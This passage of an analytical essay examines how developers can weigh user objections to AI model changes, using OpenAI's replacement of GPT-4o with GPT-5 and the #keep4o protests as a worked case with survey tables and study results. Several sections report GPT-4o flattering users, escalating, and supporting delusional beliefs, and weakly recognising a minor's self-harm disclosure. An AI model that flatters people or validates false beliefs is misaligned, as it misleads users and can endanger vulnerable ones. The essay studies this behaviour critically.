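|---|---|---|
| Keep the old option available | Taste, switching costs, attachment to what exists | People can go on using a version that misleads them |
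| Make the change opt-in | Unresolved doubts about benefits or risks | Default-followers stay with the old version |
| Run a reversible trial and set a date for asking again | Performance objections, unfamiliarity | Some harms can't be undone |
| Let affected groups refuse for themselves | Principled objections to being treated in a certain way | Refusing may be costly or may not protect them |
| Change the design to meet the reason given | Specific faults | The stated reason may not be the real one |

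Keeping the old assistant available suits a user who has written a hundred instructions for it. OpenAI did something similar when it restored GPT-4o after users objected to losing it. The developer has to pay to maintain two versions, but can set an end date for the old one and help people move their instructions before then.

An opt-in change leaves existing users undisturbed, but low uptake is weak evidence that they dislike the new version. In the earlier example of a swapped default, only the 30% who always choose the new behaviour would opt in, because the default-followers would stay with the old one.

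A trial is the most useful choice when someone says the assistant doesn't work well enough yet. Before the trial starts, the developer should state what would end it, such as the assistant hedging on more than 5% of correct answers. On the closing date, the developer should ask all participants, including those who left early, to choose between the two versions, with neither preselected.

Letting people refuse for themselves works for a patient who wants a human therapist, if one is available without a year's wait. It doesn't work for a bystander who objects to someone else's AI glasses, because she may not know they are recording. She needs a change in the glasses or a rule about where people can wear them.

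Protest responses can show what needs to change. Many participants in Frey and Pirscher's survey disliked paying for single improvements to animal welfare, but said they would pay around €10 for a guarantee that farmers treated animals well in every respect. A researcher who deleted their protests would miss a possible design for the product. *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea* likewise treats protest reasons as information about how to carry out conservation projects, separate from how much people value them.

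None of these choices will satisfy someone who thinks nobody should use AI companions, even willingly. Her objection may be fully informed, but the medical rule doesn't give her a veto, because a patient has the right to refuse only her own treatment. The developer has to judge her argument on its merits, and testing her for bias can't replace that.

### A rater's taste and a claim not to be harmed

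A rater who finds hedges tiresome is expressing a preference. She probably won't have to use the assistant herself, so her vote matters mainly as evidence of what users will like. The developer can reasonably count it with the other votes and go with the majority, especially if people who disagree can change the setting.

If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a disability benefit, that person has a different kind of objection. They claim that the system harms them, and other people's satisfaction doesn't answer that claim. Suppose 900 applicants each gain 1 unit from faster decisions, and ten eligible applicants each lose 50 because the system rejects them. The net gain is 900 − 500 = 400 units, and about 99% of applicants are better off. The ten still have a strong case for human review, and faster decisions for everyone else don't compensate them.

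The reason for an objection matters more than the role of the person who raises it. A paid rater may point out that an answer could endanger people on blood thinners, and the developer should investigate that as a claim of harm even if she is the only one to raise it. An affected user may only dislike the assistant's tone. A claim of harm can be mistaken, but the developer has to look for the harm to find out. Evidence that a benefits claimant always prefers the current system doesn't settle whether the new one wrongly refused him a benefit.

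### What to record

Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most valuation studies didn't adequately report how they had identified and treated protests. Since there are no agreed rules for doing either, Johnston and colleagues call for transparency and for analyses that show how much the treatment of suspected protests affects the results. A developer who discounts objections should publish at least the following:

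- how many people it excluded or gave less weight, how they had voted, and which groups they came from;
- which test each of them failed, with the exact questions and pass mark;
- how many supporters took the same test and failed;
- the results with everyone included, and with each excluded group put back separately;
- the cost ratio, the assumed failure rates, and the date when the developer set them;
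- the reasons the excluded people gave, in their own words where privacy allows;
- who made the decision, whether they stood to gain from the release, and when they will review it.

Putting each excluded group of raters back separately shows which exclusions decided the outcome. Suppose 400 raters judge the doubting assistant and 216 reject it. The comprehension check removes 36 rejecters and 12 accepters. The repeat check removes another 36 rejecters and 20 accepters, and nobody fails both.

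| Raters counted | Reject | Accept | Share rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 216 | 184 | 54.0% |
| All except those who failed the comprehension check | 180 | 172 | 51.1% |
| All except those who failed the repeat check | 180 | 164 | 52.3% |
| Only those who passed both | 144 | 152 | 48.6% |

A developer who published only the last row could say that most qualified raters accept the assistant. The full table shows that putting either excluded group back removes this majority. A reviewer would then want to see the comprehension questions and find out why rejecters failed them more than twice as often as accepters.

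## A worked case: the users who refused the replacement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Almost all the published evidence about these users dates from after the change, but it is enough to apply rough versions of most of the tests.

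### The removal, the return and the retirement

Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, dates most of the main events from OpenAI's own records.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering |
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users |
| 8–10 August 2025 | Agreed to restore GPT-4o for paying users |
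| September 2025 | Confirmed that it might switch sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had picked |
| November 2025 | Released GPT-5.1 |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would retire |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI reversed its decision. VentureBeat reports that GPT-4o was back as an option after 24 hours, while Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the announcement to Sunday, three days after the launch.

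OpenAI's reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o changed. GPT-5 came with a router, software that chooses a model for each request, which replaced a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). After users protested, Altman wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on in their work. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said it was retiring the model for good because newer versions had a better personality and settings for warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

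That 0.1% is weaker evidence of what people wanted than it looks. GPT-5 and its successors were the default, so people who tend to stick with defaults used them. If the figure covers all users, it includes people on the free plan, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Picking GPT-4o also no longer guaranteed getting it, because OpenAI could move an emotional conversation to another model. The figure also leaves out anyone who had already cancelled. But even 2% is a small minority, and a company can reasonably decline to maintain a separate model for so few people.

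### The reasons people gave

The protesters gathered under the hashtag #keep4o on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used it between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% described work that depended on the model and 27% described attachment to it, including 6.3% that described both. Roughly two thirds described neither. One user with a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Another, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

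Lai also searched the posts for set phrases to see whether people who complained about losing their choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights.

| What the post said about choice | Posts | Share that protested in terms of rights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only a hint of disruption | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| An explicit mention of losing choice | 41 | 14.6% |
| Words such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% |

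Posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to protest about rights (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For explicit mentions, including the coercive ones, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). Lai found no link between mentioning a loss of choice and expressing grief or betrayal; the ratio for explicit mentions was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96).

The link with rights depends heavily on the 31 posts in the last row, of which 16 protested about rights. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so a few busy people could have written most of those 16. Calling a change "forced" is also already close to complaining about rights, so part of the link may come from word choice. Lai treats the jump in the last row as suggestive and makes no claim about cause. But the posts show that some people had a complaint that a warmer GPT-5 would not have resolved.

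Yiwen Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason | What kind of objection it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% | Attachment to what exists |
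| Style and quality of the answers | 30.6% | Performance or familiarity |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Principle |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% | Performance |
| Wider social values | 25.2% | Principle |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% | Switching costs or attachment |

Among posts that appealed to users' rights, 34% gave no other reason, compared with only 11% of posts about style. Many of the other style posts also mentioned trust or a relationship. So the appeal to rights was more often the whole argument, as it would be in a principled objection. These figures are provisional, because GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts, and only one human researcher has so far checked the reasons, on a sample of 200. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that researcher's agreement with a panel of five AI models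 ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six reasons in the table.

Attachment also varies between groups of users. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) read 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. A company that read only English posts could have badly underestimated how attached its Japanese users were.

None of these figures can show what share of all users objected, or why. People who use a hashtag demanding the model's return have already taken a side, and they write their posts on X for an audience. None of the three researchers collected reasons from people who welcomed GPT-5, some of whom may simply have liked having something new.

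### Checking the complaints against the facts

Some early complaints concerned a real fault. Goldman reports that OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing after the launch, so a user who found GPT-5's answers poor in the first few days may have judged them correctly. Her objection was about performance, so it should have ended once the router worked.

The complaint that no equivalent existed was also partly accurate. Some users hoped to keep using GPT-4o through the API, the interface that gives software developers access to OpenAI's models. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed copy still available dated from November 2024, so it lacked the updates that people had been using in 2025.

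A third complaint was that the newer models had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times on each of three OpenAI models and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies. The oldest and newest models scored as follows.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
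| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ significantly in empathy, but they did on the other two measures. In a conversation where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's early replies scored 3.6 for recognising the danger, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that what users experienced as lost empathy was a change in how the models handle risk.

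The complaint fails on this measure, but the measure is a poor test of it. GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for the protesters. The researchers told every model to be warm, which may have hidden the difference users noticed. The scripted user sent the same messages whatever the model replied, so the two could not build rapport. The scores also cluster near the top of the scale and come from the researchers' own scoring platform.

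Users who said that the assistant's manner had changed were right. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive and reduced its use of emojis, and after the protest the company promised to make the model warmer. This evidence supports the complaint that "it no longer talks to me the way it did", but not the separate claim that "it has lost its empathy".

### Comparisons with the names hidden

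Participants in two comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5 didn't know which model was which. In one, Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations about subjects such as sensitive life advice and everyday frustrations, with the models' replies shown side by side as A and B. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest ties. They often found GPT-4o more natural, but reported problems with flattery in 9% of its answers, compared with 2% of GPT-5's.

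Surge AI calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but if evaluators had no overall preference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Surge AI also paid for the study, and its conclusion that developers need to work more on personalisation would suit its business.

The other comparison was a public website where an anonymous developer let people vote between unlabelled answers. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5. People chose whether to post, and some played only five rounds. A player with no preference would pick the same model at least four times in 37.5% of five-round games, so many of the posted results may mean very little. The developer also told both models to answer briefly and without formatting so that their styles wouldn't identify them, which made the test fairer but removed much of what people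 were arguing about.

The two comparisons suggest that people are split fairly evenly when they see short, unlabelled answers from both models. GPT-5 was not the collapse in quality that some posts described, and some people liked GPT-4o's style even without seeing its name. Familiarity could still explain their preference, because an evaluator who had used ChatGPT for a year might prefer the style she was used to without recognising it as GPT-4o's.

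Short blind exchanges are a poor test of what long-term users said they had lost. Rui's user had months of shared conversations, none of which are in a stranger's prompt to "Model A". The business owner had learned which instructions worked, but an evaluator who starts afresh each time can't use that knowledge. For someone attached to a particular companion, hiding the name removes what she values, as the blind taste tests did for drinkers of the original Coca-Cola.

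The models in a test may not behave like the ones people used. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the ChatGPT website and half through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour through the API as on the website. When they repeated the test through the same API two months later, the behaviour had reversed. Surge AI also used the API, so its evaluators may have tested a GPT-4o that behaved differently from the one protesters missed.

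A more suitable test would have long-term users spend a few weeks using one of the two models with their own saved history and instructions, without telling them which model it was. Many would probably work out which one they had, so the test wouldn't be fully blind.

### Whether people got used to GPT-5

The best evidence of how opinion changed over time comes from Reddit. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, 2026) collected 668,063 posts about AI assistants from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to label opinions as positive, neutral or negative. For each OpenAI release, they compared the 46 days before with the 46 days after.

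| Release | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −3.5 points | +10.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 points | −4.3 points |

Negative posts about OpenAI's models had already been increasing, but only by about 0.12 points a week, which explains less than one of the 10.3 points. Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe the recovery as de-escalation more than enthusiasm. People complained less about removed features and lost trust, but did not become much fonder of the product.

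This looks like habituation, but several other things had changed by November. Paying users had GPT-4o back, which answered part of the complaint. GPT-5.1 was a different product, and OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped its personality. Some of the angriest people may also have left, either because they cancelled their subscriptions or because they tired of arguing. The comparisons included 9,106 posts from the weeks after GPT-5's release but only 5,149 from the weeks before GPT-5.1, fewer than the 7,588 from before the protest. The researchers counted posts and didn't follow the same people, so they can't separate these explanations.

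The campaigners' opposition shows little sign of fading. Yiwen Wu found that posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement in February 2026, six months after the first removal. This doesn't prove that individuals kept objecting, since new people may have joined and the number of posts also depends on how well a campaign is organised. But a dislike of the unfamiliar should have weakened after half a year with the newer models.

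Even a study that followed the same users would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-5 without publishing version numbers. Naito limited data collection to 48 hours for this reason. If a user complained in August and was content in October, an outside researcher could not know whether she or the model had changed. OpenAI could have solved this by publishing a dated list of its changes.

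### When attachment may come from flattery

Users had also complained in April 2025, when the update to GPT-4o made it so flattering that some called it "cartoonish". In August, users complained about a model that flattered less. The reversal test is designed to detect this pattern of rejecting change in both directions, but different users may have complained each time. Someone who objected both times might also have had a good reason, such as wanting kindness without empty praise.

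The more serious difficulty is that flattery may have created the attachment. If an assistant praises people until they grow fond of it, their fondness is an effect of the behaviour in dispute, as Bob's approval was after the conspiracy theories had changed him. GPT-4o did flatter users more than GPT-5 does. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI cut flattering responses from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues had another AI play users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, bad advice and support for delusions. They also cite reports linking long chatbot conversations to psychosis, hospital admissions and a few suicides, so users' safety was at stake as well as their tastes.

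Many users rejected this account of themselves. Of the posts in Yiwen Wu's collection that made a demand, 12.9% objected to being portrayed as addicted, deluded or fake. One user whom Lai quotes wrote, "The Human-AI connection is not a bug," and others said that GPT-4o had eased their anxiety or depression. Their argument has some force, because people commonly grow attached to those who treat them kindly, and the origin of an attachment doesn't settle whether it is good for them. A company that treats affection for the model as a symptom can also treat every defence of that affection as a symptom, and then nothing a user says could count as a reason.

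Warmth also differs from flattery. GPT-4o won 48% of Surge AI's comparisons, and evaluators reported flattery in only 9% of its answers, so at least 39 of those 48 points came from conversations in which they saw no flattery. But people often fail to notice when an assistant is simply taking their side, so the true number may be lower. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants rated a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable when it had instructions to flatter them more. More flattery therefore doesn't reliably win affection, at least in brief conversations about a single decision, though it could over a year.

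But the users' reply can't show that GPT-4o was good for them, because an assistant can comfort people while harming them. Someone whose assistant has supported a false belief, for example, may feel very well understood. Being content with GPT-5 doesn't show that it was good for users either, since Kirgis and colleagues found that it still flattered people and seldom disagreed with them.

OpenAI could run a helpful experiment by offering attached users a version with GPT-4o's warmth that tells them plainly when they are wrong. Those who accept it wanted warmth. Those who refuse may have wanted agreement, or they may want GPT-4o itself, so the company would have to ask them which. OpenAI says that its later models have more personality and adjustable warmth, but low use of GPT-4o doesn't show that those models satisfied the people who were attached to it.

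### Which objections were informed

People who complained about losing GPT-4o without warning had an informed objection. They understood what OpenAI had done, and their reason held whether or not GPT-5 was better. Altman conceded much of their point within days.

People whose work relied on GPT-4o were also well informed, at least about how losing it would disrupt their own work. Most of them probably needed time to adapt more than they needed permanent access to the model. The disruption has also recurred. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release, so anyone who had rebuilt their instructions around it had to start again.

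Familiarity with GPT-4o most likely explains the objections of people who said only that GPT-5 felt wrong or strange. One user compared switching to meeting a new person, which is uncomfortable at first and usually gets easier. It is impossible to tell how many people objected for this reason, because complaints about style mix discomfort with judgements of quality, and GPT-4o was also preferred in nearly half the blind evaluations.

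This evidence isn't enough to tell which attached users had informed objections. One user may have valued a particular companion in the way Cohen defends and another may have missed being agreed with, yet both could have written the same post. Nor is it enough to classify the 60% of posts that gave no reason. Some of the people who wrote them may have had no settled view, but slogans are normal in a campaign, and someone who posts one may have excellent reasons.

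Advance notice would have separated people who needed time from those who wanted GPT-4o itself. After three months with help moving their work, only the second group should still object. Platformer argues for at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm. Users had no notice period in August 2025, and most had 15 days in 2026. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside custom assistants for seven weeks longer. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also describes a setting that lets organisations turn older models back on for a limited time, so overlap was technically possible.

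Before the launch, OpenAI could have run a swapped-default experiment to measure how much users' choices depended on the default. Some randomly selected users would have started with GPT-5 and the others with GPT-4o. OpenAI's later figure of 0.1% can't replace this experiment because there was no second group to compare it with.

A month-long trial could then have followed the same people while OpenAI kept both models unchanged. If complaints about coldness faded, follow-up questions could have shown whether users had learned something about GPT-5, got used to it or given up. The trial should also have tracked users' wellbeing and how each model responded to signs of crisis, because even a user's well-informed wish to keep GPT-4o doesn't make the model safe for a teenager who tells it about self-harm.
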